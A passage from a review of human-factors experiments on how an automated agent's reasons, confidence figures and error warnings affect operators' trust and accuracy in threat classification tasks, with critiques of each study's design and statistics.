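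Chan used a version of the Jian scale to measure trust in the agent's analysis of information separately from trust in its recommendations. Trust in the analysis rose significantly between the simplest and fullest displays, by about half a point. Trust in the recommendations rose by about a third of a point, which was not significant. With every display, participants trusted the analysis more than the recommendations, and they were right to, because only the recommendations were ever wrong. This is an example of what Lee and See call specificity. Participants had no feedback during the sessions, so they must have learned to make this distinction from practice or by noticing errors themselves.

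This experiment has the same ambiguity as the pilots' displays. Apart from the agent's panel, the screen showed only the radar picture and the identification broadcast. With markers alone, participants knew that the agent had coded the visual identity red, but not what its camera had found. The written reasons described what the camera had found, and participants could use the decision tree to interpret that description. Some of the extra correct acceptances may therefore have come from people who worked out the answer themselves. Chan recommends that future studies include a condition in which the agent gives no recommendation.

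### Reasons that people could already see

If extra facts about the object explain Chan's gains, reasons that add few new facts should help less. An experiment on hostile ships comes close to testing this. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruited participants online and analysed data from 126 of them. Each participant steered a ship around a screen with six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted, moving closer, or shadowed, copying the participant's movements to keep its distance. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour, which is a simplified form of threat classification.

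Three of the harmless ships headed for invisible destinations and two patrolled in rectangles. Every ship also made a random move about a quarter of the time, so a single suspicious move proved little. Participants could steer for up to 35 moves before answering and had to remember how each ship had responded to their moves.

From the sixth move, an automated aid coloured the ship most likely to be hostile yellow. The aid was a working but very simple algorithm that counted how often each ship had moved as a hunting or shadowing ship would, and chose the ship with the highest count. Half the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. Patton and colleagues, unlike Chan, compared separate groups.

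With the aid, participants identified the ship and behaviour correctly on 75 per cent of trials, well above their unaided score but below the aid's own accuracy of 87 per cent. The added sentence made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw it followed the aid on 88 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for those who did not. When the aid was wrong, those who saw the sentence followed it on 74 per cent of trials and the others on 68 per cent. This difference could mean that the sentence made wrong highlights more persuasive, but it is not significant, and a typical participant would have seen only about two wrong highlights in 16 aided trials.

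Trust did rise, from 5.03 without the sentence to 5.49 with it, on a single seven-point question. So explanations can make people trust an aid more without helping them use it better, and an experimenter who measured only trust would have concluded that the sentence helped.

Participants noticed the sentence, pausing for 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues suggest that they had little need for the information in it. Once someone looked at the right ship, its behaviour was easy to recognise. Participants who chose the right ship also named the right behaviour about 93 per cent of the time, with or without the reason. The hard part was knowing where to look, and the yellow highlight had already directed their attention. The researchers also suggest that keeping track of the ships may leave people little capacity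 to use an explanation.

This experiment and Chan's differ in too many ways to compare directly, including the task, the design and the agent's reliability. But the results fit the idea that reasons improve accuracy mainly when they contain useful evidence that the operator lacks. The reasons in Chan's task were the only description of what the aircraft's camera had found, while those in Patton and colleagues' task restated movements that participants had already watched.

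### Evidence without a recommendation

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) separated an agent's help from the graphics meant to explain it. The 180 online participants played a game in which they shot down missiles heading for cities. Thirty per cent of the missiles were harmless, and moving clouds hid part of the screen. Participants had to tell threats from non-threats, but they also had to aim and fire quickly, so the task was only partly threat classification.

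A simulated aiming agent could move the crosshair for participants. The researchers set it to be wrong on 20 per cent of its decisions, either by targeting harmless missiles or ignoring dangerous ones. Each participant played with no help, with the agent alone, with one of six kinds of graphic alone, and with the agent and that graphic together. Thirty people tried each graphic.

The main performance comparisons use the sessions with a graphic but no aiming agent. The table shows how much each graphic changed performance compared with the session with no help. Recall is the share of dangerous missiles that the participant hit, and precision is the share of hits that were on dangerous missiles.

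| Graphic | SAT level | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangles for threats, green shapes for the rest | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Numbers for the order in which to hit missiles | 1 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Red squares, larger and more opaque for urgent threats | 2 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Lines showing where missiles were heading | 2 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned sequence of targets | 3 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
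| The team's current score and its trend | 3 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Labelling each missile as a threat or not, the simplest form of classification advice, gave no benefit here, but showing the missiles' paths did. The path graphic is listed as an explanation of why the agent chose its targets, but a player with no aiming agent could use it just as well, because whether a missile threatens a city depends on its path. In these sessions the graphic was task information, so the improvement is not evidence about whether explaining an agent helps.

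The planned sequence of targets was the graphic most concerned with the agent's own behaviour, but its poor scores come from sessions in which the agent was not aiming. When the agent was aiming, participants who could see its plan took control from it less than those who saw any of three other graphics, including the missile paths. Knowing what the agent will do next may reduce the urge to intervene. But players who intervene less might also leave more of the agent's mistakes uncorrected, and control time alone cannot show whether the extra reliance was justified.

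Daronnat and colleagues contradict themselves on trust. They report in their results section that participants with the threat labels and the aiming agent trusted it significantly less than those who saw its plan, but in their discussion they report that these participants trusted it significantly more. The printed effect size fits the results section, because it means that a randomly chosen participant with the threat labels would report higher trust than one with the plan about 35 per cent of the time. They found no significant differences in workload between the graphics.

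In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a working model of an assistant that chooses which features of a network intrusion alert, such as packet counts or payload information, to show an analyst. Because records from real analysts were scarce, the researchers trained it to imitate the choices of simulated analysts, which were themselves machine-learning programs.

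Most of the 13 human participants were unfamiliar with the work, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before. They saw every feature of an alert in the baseline condition and only those the assistant had selected in the assisted condition. The display included statistics on past values and explanations computed with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a classifier's output towards or away from a given class. The display showed this evidence for and against each class but did not recommend one.

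With the selected features, participants classified 86.5 per cent of alerts correctly, compared with 65.4 per cent when they saw everything. They also took less time, 142 seconds per alert compared with 187. Although they performed better, their average trust in the explanations was slightly lower, 4.95 compared with 5.23. Bunting's evading pilots also performed better with a display that held less information.

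This result comes from a small sample. The 13 participants each classified four alerts per condition, for a total of 52 decisions per condition, and the improvement was 11 more correct answers. Seven of those 11 came from one difficult type of alert, a harmless event that a classifier might easily mistake for an attack. No participant classified it correctly when shown all the features, but seven did when shown the selected ones. A different choice of difficult alerts could have changed the result considerably.

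In a third condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set. Accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent and the time per alert rose to 183 seconds. Access to the full set may have undone the benefit of selection, but participants may also have been tired, because Singh and colleagues always ran this condition last. The participants also lacked the expertise to know when an extra feature was worth checking, so an experienced analyst might use the choice better.

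### Separating the explanation from the evidence

An experimenter could separate the two effects with four versions of the ship display, all including the agent's recommendation. The first would show the recommendation alone. The second would add a neutral list of facts about the ship: the deck machinery, the circling and the absence of emissions. The third would instead add an explanation of how the agent reached its answer, for example that it relied on visual identity and speed and had no access to the identification broadcast. The fourth would add both the facts and the explanation.

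If the neutral list raised accuracy as much as the full display, the benefit would come from the evidence. The explanation would have added a benefit of its own if participants caught more errors only when they knew how the agent had reached its answer. Another display with irrelevant text of the same length could show how much of any delay came from reading alone.

Even if the text helps operators, a designer needs to know why, because the two possible reasons call for different displays. If the evidence in the text helps them, the designer could show it before the recommendation, or without one, and reduce the risk that operators accept wrong advice because it comes with a convincing argument. If operators need to understand the agent, the most useful line for the cable ship may be that the agent has never received the broadcast, which Chan's reasons did not mention.

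## Showing how sure the agent is and where it errs

The line "its course left the shipping lane" gives a reason for classifying the cable ship as suspect. The operator can check it against the radar picture and look for facts that it omits. The line "70 per cent sure" indicates how often such recommendations turn out to be right. The operator can use it to decide how much contrary evidence to require before overruling this one, but it contains no facts about the ship to check. If the figure varies from track to track, the operator can also use it to decide which recommendations to examine first.

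From a statement such as "this agent tends to raise false alarms", an operator learns which kind of error to expect. An operator who knows that the agent labels too many harmless ships "suspect" should check that label carefully and can accept "neutral" with less checking. The operator may therefore need opposite checking habits for two equally accurate agents if one mostly misses threats and the other mostly raises false alarms.

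In signal detection terms, a reason could improve the operator's sensitivity (d') by giving them something to test, while a single reliability figure should only move their threshold for accepting advice (c).

### Reliability and false alarms

Soldiers have to set such a threshold when they use a combat identification system, which is meant to stop them shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the system can report only "unknown", because the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. How the soldier should respond to an "unknown" depends on how often unknown targets prove hostile.

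In a 2009 threat classification experiment, *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands varied the reliability of a simulated aid and told only half the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their response bias to the aid's reliability more appropriately. *Beyond identity*, a 2011 follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, examined ways of building reliability information into the system itself so that soldiers would not have to remember it.

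In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) told people the direction of an automated system's errors as well as their number. Seventy adults, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor, a threat classification task with two possible answers. A simulated recognition system drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. The researchers scripted its errors to create two settings with the same overall accuracy. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

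| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a mine that got a box | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Images without a mine that got a box | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| All images classified correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Chance that a box is right | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that no box is right | 80% | 88% |

At the high setting, an operator should trust a box less and the absence of a box more. Every participant worked at both settings, but only half learned which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate. The uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine at the high setting (their response bias, c, fell from 1.12 to 1.01), although mines were no more common. The informed participants' bias barely moved, from 1.12 to 1.09. The information seems to have kept them from adopting the system's bias.

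The information did not help participants find mines. Sensitivity was no better in the informed group, and at the high setting both groups did worse than in a later block without the system. After practice, participants working alone were right on 84 per cent of images, compared with 81 and 82 per cent with the system's help. A person and a system that are each about 83 per cent accurate and make errors independently could in principle reach about 89 per cent together, so participants were combining the two sources of evidence poorly.

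The informed group trusted the system more, even though they had learned how often it raised false alarms. The difference was modest (p = 0.040), and a questionnaire score cannot show whether the higher trust was better calibrated.

The script's wording may have limited the value of the information. Participants were told to expect a false alarm on 24 or 12 per cent of "the trials", but those were percentages of the images without a mine, equal to 12 and 6 per cent of all images. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies state the chance that a box is right, which is what the operator needs to know. That chance depends heavily on how common mines are. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, fewer than 4 per cent of the boxes at the high setting would be right.

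### Telling people in advance how the agent works

An experimenter can also explain before the task what an agent takes into account. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, did this in a ship collision task, which is related to threat classification but has participants choose a manoeuvre instead of a label. The 72 undergraduates, who took part online, steered a ship to avoid another approaching from the right. Under the rules of the road, they should generally have turned right to pass behind it. A scripted aid recommended a turn, but in the wrong direction on 4 of the 32 trials that needed one.

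The aid gave each possible turn penalties for passing too close, straying from the original course and breaking the rules of the road, then recommended the turn with the lower total. Participants knew these three criteria but not how the aid scored them. An earlier version, which some of the same researchers had tested in 2020, did not take the rules into account. Pharmer and colleagues expected people to be more willing to accept a left turn, which was against the rules, if they knew that the aid had included the rules in its calculation and still recommended the turn.

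Participants followed 72 per cent of correct turn recommendations, compared with 66 per cent in the earlier experiment. Compliance with wrong advice fell from 85 to 68 per cent. These changes may reflect better judgement, although participants still accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice, and each saw only four wrong recommendations.

The evidence that the explanation caused the change is weak. Pharmer and colleagues had no group who used the new aid without the explanation, so they compared their participants with different people using a different algorithm. Their figures also conflict. They attribute the gain mainly to left turns, where they say compliance rose from 48 to 61 per cent, but in their introduction they give the earlier figure as 63 per cent, which would mean no gain. They also claim better task performance in the abstract, but conclude in the general discussion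 that ships passed no further apart than before.

Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, compared people who knew where an agent was more accurate with people who did not, as both groups watched the same agent. The 24 participants, all employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, saw a letter, S or H, followed by a simulated classifier's answer. The task was much simpler than threat classification, and participants only watched. In some blocks the classifier was better with one letter. For example, it might be right on 80 per cent of S's and 40 per cent of H's, giving an overall accuracy of 60 per cent. Half the participants learned beforehand which letter it handled better.

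The researchers recorded brain activity to measure how strongly people reacted to each error. One late response was larger for errors by a classifier that was 90 per cent accurate than for errors by one that was 60 per cent accurate, presumably because the rarer errors were more surprising. If the warning had shaped expectations, informed participants should have reacted less to errors on the weaker letter, but they did not. Their trust ratings also did not differ from the other group's.

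Two groups of 12 are too few to support Stites and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot use a written description to interpret an agent's answers as they appear. Participants also saw the true letter on every trial, so the uninformed group could discover the bias by watching. A naval operator rarely finds out straight away whether a label was right, and so has more to gain from a warning. The brain responses may also be too coarse a measure to pick up this kind of expectation. In both groups, they did not differ between errors on the stronger and weaker letters, although participants rated the 60 per cent classifier as more trustworthy on its stronger letter.

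### Confidence beside each recommendation

Pharmer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 56 undergraduates, half of whom also saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. The aid was now wrong on 8 of the 32 turns, and more often when the two possible turns were hard to tell apart. The confidence figures varied with the difficulty of the trial, but much less than the aid's actual accuracy did. The last column of the table averages all participants, including those who saw no confidence figures.

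| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 (100%) | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) | 64% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the distance between the ships. Participants who saw them accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not. That difference was not significant, but there was no sign that the figures helped people catch errors.

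Pharmer and colleagues expected people to rely on the aid more when the problem was hard, but participants followed it less, perhaps because they had learned from feedback after each trial that it made more mistakes on close calls. If they could already recognise a close call from the ships' positions, the confidence figure would have added little. The highest confidence figures, 75 to 80 per cent, were also misleading, because the advice they accompanied was never wrong.

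*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compares confidence with reasons in a single experiment. In a task again related to threat classification, 131 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a scripted agent that recommended the better vehicle three times out of four. The plain display showed how much weight the agent gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how the agent scored each vehicle on these three factors and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Every participant used both displays, and about half also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 and 60 per cent.

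With the fuller display, which gave reasons, participants accepted more correct advice, had a higher d', decided faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust. But they did not reject more wrong advice, and they leaned further towards agreeing. Chan found much the same pattern in the ship experiment, which had only six wrong recommendations per display. This experiment had 25, so the lack of improvement in rejecting wrong advice is harder to attribute to chance.

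It is also more surprising, because this display showed evidence of the error. When the agent overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the agent's graph. Chan's agent, by contrast, gave only true reasons. However, comparing the map and graph takes effort. Spotting a mistake was also not enough to justify overruling the agent, because in a tenth of the trials where its advice was right, it made a mistake that did not affect its choice.

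The confidence labels had no overall effect on any measure, but participants did use them. When the agent was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice, and they took longer. This shifted response bias (c) without changing sensitivity (d'), and the effects on the two kinds of trial roughly cancelled out. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to consult the agent's reasons at the right moment, but the fuller display was no more useful on those trials.

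### What a confidence figure is worth

Confidence could hardly have helped much in that experiment, even if participants had used it perfectly. For advice that is right with probability p, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is:

c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d'

The operator in the earlier worked example has a d' of 1.97. Without confidence labels, the best single threshold for advice that is right 75 per cent of the time is −0.56, which gives 87.0 per cent correct answers. With the labels, the best thresholds are −1.12 for advice that is right 90 per cent of the time and −0.21 for advice that is right 60 per cent of the time. These give 92.9 and 84.3 per cent correct, an average of 88.6, so the labels improve accuracy by less than two percentage points.

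An operator who cannot judge the advice would gain nothing from seeing how confident the agent is, because advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth accepting. The same applies to the collision task, where even the least confident recommendations were right more than half the time.

Showing the agent's confidence is more useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. The 2024 paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, published in 2006, on pilots dealing with ice in flight. High-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. Pilots who saw the agent's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. If both levels were equally common, the operator in the example would gain nearly six points from such labels. Some pilots rejected all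 low-confidence advice, which was a sensible rule but meant they also rejected the quarter that was right.

### Confidence from a working classifier

In a scripted experiment, the researcher sets how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A real agent has to estimate its own chance of error, and often does so badly. For example, a neural network that classifies images gives each possible label a probability and chooses the label with the highest. Designers often use that label's probability as a confidence figure, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it matches the network's accuracy, and it can be very high even when the label is wrong.

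Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested an alternative with a working classifier of everyday pictures such as birds, trucks and ships. They trained a second network to predict whether the classifier's label was correct. The second network's scores separated correct labels from wrong ones much more cleanly than the usual probabilities did.

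Each participant worked through 50 pictures with each version. Both versions labelled 80 per cent of pictures correctly, so they differed only in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. When confidence was low, the classifier asked for help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The label and the confidence figure appeared only after the decision. Any gain in accuracy therefore came from better-timed requests for help, though seeing the confidence figures may have affected trust, which participants rated after each picture.

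In the first round, with eight participants, trust was about 34 per cent higher with the better self-assessment. Participants took over unnecessarily on 4.1 pictures instead of 9.4, and let 2.4 errors through instead of 4.8. The team's accuracy was 95 per cent instead of 90. In a second round with eight participants and a new method of deciding when to ask for help, trust was about 52 per cent higher.

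Because everyone used both versions, eight people were enough to detect a large and consistent difference (p = 0.0002 for trust in the first round). They were too few to estimate its size precisely, so the gap between 34 and 52 per cent could reflect the new method or chance. The participants also do not represent operators in general, since all 16 were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers work, and all had experience with AI. Asking for help was unusually effective in this task because anyone can recognise a truck, whereas an operator asked to take over a doubtful radar track may be no surer than the agent.

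Warmsley and colleagues modelled their study on a 2021 experiment by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing an image classifier's confidence did not raise trust. They suspect this was because the confidence scores were ordinary label probabilities. Their own results are consistent with that explanation, but they compared only good and poor self-assessment, with no condition in which the agent gave no self-assessment.

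Low confidence can also have different causes. A classifier might be unable to tell apart two types of ship in its training data, or it might meet a cable-repair ship when that data contained none. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people online to correct a classifier of cats and dogs. The task is related to threat classification but has low stakes, and the researchers set the errors in advance. Each screen showed 15 pictures for 18 seconds. Five had wrong labels, and a yellow border marked each of these as low confidence. One group saw errors only on cats and dogs, and the other saw errors only on animals outside the training categories, such as squirrels.

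Participants who saw errors on unfamiliar animals felt they better understood how the classifier worked (3.18 compared with 2.85 on a five-point scale). They did not rate its performance significantly higher or say they were more willing to rely on it. They corrected errors about half a second faster but caught slightly fewer, 4.25 out of five compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent, but caution that such a small difference could be due to chance.

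Some participants went straight to the pictures with yellow borders. Others noticed that only those pictures were wrong, but still did not trust the classifier and checked all 15. Still others ignored the borders and checked every picture, and one of them felt that this defeated the purpose of the algorithm. Every participant saw the borders, so the experiment did not measure how many errors people would have caught without them.

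## Explaining what the agent has learned

In most of the experiments so far, the agent worked the same way from the first trial to the last. An operator who noticed on Monday that it mislabelled cable-repair ships could expect the same mistake on Tuesday. But some agents learn, meaning data or experience changes how they turn sensor readings into recommendations. If the ship agent retrains overnight on corrected labels, it may stop making Monday's errors and start making new ones.

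Suppose the agent learns from a week of corrections that deck machinery usually belongs to harmless ships. It stops labelling cable ships "suspect", but it now labels a hostile minelayer "neutral", because minelayers carry deck machinery too. An operator who still double-checks every "suspect" label and accepts every "neutral" one will miss the minelayer. The operator's trust was well calibrated before the corrections, but a display that gives only the reasons for each label may not reveal that this has changed.

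### Reasons, policies and changes

An agent's policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what it does in each situation. An explanation can cover one decision, the whole policy, or how experience changed the policy. The wording in the table is invented.

| What the explanation covers | Example for the ship agent | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Suspect, because the deck machinery matches no merchant type. | Check this track |
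| The policy | Ships that circle outside the lane with unidentified machinery get the label "suspect". | Predict the label for other tracks |
| A change in the policy | After last week's corrections, deck machinery counts for less. | Stop expecting some old errors and look for new ones |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division, taken from a survey by Milani and colleagues. It separates explanations of single actions, of long-term behaviour, and of the learning process. The learning category also includes explanations of an agent's goals or of its internal model of the world, so a study can fall into it without describing what the agent learned or when.

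### How a robot builds its explanations

The most detailed experiments on automatically generated explanations use a simulated reconnaissance robot. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill asked people to search a foreign town with the robot, eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on or take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

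The robot's sensor readings were simulated, but it was a working model that calculated its own recommendations. It used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical method for choosing actions when some facts about the world are hidden. For each building, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The robot starts with a probability for each hidden fact, such as whether there are gunmen inside.
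2. It takes readings from a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone.
3. It updates the probabilities, using a model of how often each sensor gives each reading when a threat is present and when it is absent.
4. It works out the likely results of declaring the building safe or dangerous, weighs the participant's health against lost time, and chooses the declaration with the higher expected value.
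5. It inserts the results into sentences with blanks that the researchers wrote in advance.

For example, the camera in a doctor's office might show nobody while the microphone picks up an unfriendly conversation. The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the two sensors err independently.

| | Gunmen inside | No gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the scan | 0.20 | 0.80 |
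| Chance that the camera shows nobody | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Chance of picking up unfriendly talk | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Product of the three | 0.014 | 0.038 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of gunmen is 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.038), or about 27 per cent. If the robot's weights favour saving time at that level of risk, it fills in the template: "I think the doctor's office is safe. I am 73% confident about this assessment." With the camera reading alone, its confidence would have been 97 per cent, so the conflict between the sensors lowers the confidence it reports.

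Other templates give the sensor readings, the chance of injury without protective gear, or how often the robot expects a sensor to fail. The last kind, for example that the camera misses gunmen 30 per cent of the time, describes the agent and applies to every building. It resembles the warning that the ship agent never receives the identification broadcast, but Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of explanation.

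Learning here means changing the sensor model, which stays fixed when the robot updates a probability for one building. Suppose the camera in the example is broken and shows nobody in any building. Given the same readings, the chance of gunmen is then 78 per cent, but the robot still calculates 27 per cent. A robot that learned would compare its readings with what the participant found inside and give the camera less weight. It could also explain the change: "My camera missed gunmen in three buildings, so I now rely on it less." The reconnaissance robot does neither, so experiments with it are about reasoning.

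### Explanations from a reliable and an unreliable robot

Wang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 140 of them. Each participant completed three missions with one of six versions of the robot. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when gunmen were inside, so about one in six of its recommendations was wrong. At each ability level, one version gave no explanation, one reported its confidence, and one reported the readings from its three sensors. Participants learned whether the robot had been right by entering the building.

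*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) covers largely the same participants, plus groups whose robot reported only on the chemical sensor and the camera. The table gives the results for the low-ability robot. The last two rows are not in the paper. Because participants had only two options, these rows can be calculated from the rates of following advice and deciding correctly, assuming one recommendation in six was wrong. They are approximate because the search restarted after a death, which may have changed that proportion.

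| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Right advice followed | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
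| Wrong advice followed | 57% | 59% | 33% | 28% |

Someone who always obeyed this robot would have made the correct decision about 83 per cent of the time. Participants given no explanation did worse, and those given three sensor readings or a confidence figure did better. Those two explanations significantly raised trust, self-reported understanding, correct decisions and mission success. They did not significantly change how often people followed the robot overall, because participants accepted more of its correct advice and less of its incorrect advice. Sensitivity (d'), calculated from the last two rows, rises from about 0.6 with no explanation to 1.8 with three sensor readings and 2.3 with a confidence figure. Chan's participants, by contrast, caught no more errors when given fuller explanations.

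When the camera missed a gunman, the robot reported that it had seen none, just as it did in a safe building. Even if participants worked out that the camera was faulty, they still didn't know when to put on the gear. The two-sensor explanation gave them a second clue about the gunmen by adding the microphone reading. The confidence figure helped in a similar way because it fell when the faulty camera disagreed with a working sensor. Both explanations helped people identify the wrong recommendations, but the microphone reading is also evidence about the building, so the benefit may have little to do with understanding the robot.

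The groups were not strictly comparable. According to the companion paper, the researchers ran the no-explanation and two-sensor groups first, then added the other explanations after a preliminary analysis. Only groups that received explanations lost participants because of incomplete records. Of about 100 people assigned to the later groups, 81 remained. If the least careful people dropped out, the results would overstate how well those groups performed. But even if everyone missing had failed every mission, the success rate with the low-ability robot would still have been about 67 per cent for the three-sensor explanation and 74 per cent for the confidence explanation, compared with 52 per cent for no explanation.

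An earlier paper should not count as separate evidence either. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) reported a pilot with 121 people that used the two-sensor message. Participants felt they understood the robot better (5.8 compared with 5.2), but did not trust it significantly more or complete more missions. The pilot appears to be the first round of the 2016 work, because its 121 participants and the later 81 add up to the 202 in the companion paper.

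With the high-ability robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Trust was already between 6.2 and 6.6 in every group. Participants followed 93 per cent of the robot's recommendations when it gave no explanation and 88 per cent when it stated its confidence. That gap could be chance, but a robot that is always right yet reports only 78 per cent confidence might well make people needlessly cautious.

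Explanations raised trust in the low-ability robot almost to the level of trust in the perfect one, although they did not make its recommendations more accurate. This could be overtrust by Lee and See's definition. Wang and colleagues argue that the explanations made the robot more useful because people could tell when to disregard it, and the decision results support this. Trust may also have risen simply because participants survived more missions.

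Felt understanding is harder to defend as a measure. It rose when the robot gave a confidence figure, even though the figure contained no information about how the robot worked or which sensor was broken. It was also much higher for the perfect robot (5.82) than for the faulty one (3.66) when neither gave any explanation. People may partly have been rating how well the task went.

### Putting a learned policy into words

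The robot's designers wrote its probabilities and goals explicitly, so a template could refer to them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead finds its policy by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The policy is usually stored in a neural network as thousands or millions of numbers, which have no obvious translation into sentences.

One approach is to express the policy as a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an action. For a reconnaissance robot, the first question might be whether the microphone picked up unfriendly talk, and the next whether the chemical sensor found anything. The tree describes the whole policy, and the path taken through it explains a single decision. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) studied how decision-tree explanations affect transparency.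 If the agent kept learning, an operator could in principle compare the old tree with the new one, though a large tree might change in too many places to follow.

Wang, Karpurapu and Holder (2022) found that trees can also be too long to read. In *Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment*, they built software to name the group behind a network attack, which is a form of threat classification. Real military incident reports were too sensitive to use, so they simulated a set from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded each attack as 191 ones and zeros, each showing whether the attackers had used a particular technique. To imitate groups that vary their methods, they then flipped 38 of these entries at random.

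They trained five kinds of classifier on these records and looked for one they could explain. In one example, the decision tree's explanation was a list of eleven techniques, which they judged too difficult for novices. They chose a method that compares an attack with the typical pattern of each group. The display lists the nearest groups and gives the distance to each as a confidence score. An analyst can see which other groups are plausible, but the score is not the probability that the answer is right.

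The nearest-group method was 93 per cent accurate and the tree 88 per cent, while two methods that the researchers did not use for explanations reached 97 and 98 per cent. These results contradict their claim that the first two methods outperformed the others. In effect, they gave up about five percentage points of accuracy for a more readable explanation. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the extra errors an analyst would catch.

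The paper's abstract also promises explanations of how the software learned its policies, but the explanations described in the paper cover individual classifications and likely next steps in an attack. An analyst would not learn from them which past incidents shaped the classifier, or whether new data had changed it. The paper reports no experiment with people, but it describes a testbed for one, in which a participant reads the software's analysis and divides limited working hours among vulnerable machines.

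### Where the training runs out

Past performance can also mislead when the agent stays the same but the situation changes. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. One agent seemed to hide until enemies had passed, but it played much worse when the researchers removed a single enemy. They concluded that it had no robust strategy and was using the enemies' positions as a signal for how to move.

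Their display was meant to show people when the agent was outside its experience. A graph tracked two measures during the game:

- Value estimate error is the gap between the reward the network predicted and the reward the agent went on to collect.
- Distance to the nearest training sample is how far the current screen is from the most similar one in training, judged by the network's own internal features.

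A small error on an unfamiliar screen suggests that the agent learned something general. It is weaker evidence on a familiar screen, because the agent may have encountered that position before. For a ship classifier, a large distance from the training examples could indicate to the operator that none of them resembled this cable ship.

The display also had a written interpretation, a short note on how the agent was trained, and pictures of altered boards. A green border marked boards on which the agent would keep more than 75 per cent of its usual score, and a red border marked the rest. This version of the display could not run live because the researchers had to play each game to the end to calculate the error.

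Druce and colleagues tested 18 people, some of whom saw all this while the others saw only the game. Both groups watched three agents play, filled in questionnaires, and used 36 still images to predict how each agent would do, but they did not classify threats. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.32 with the display and 2.60 without it. Druce and colleagues call the increase statistically significant in the abstract, but report in the results section that it was not (p = 0.058). That value matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.12.

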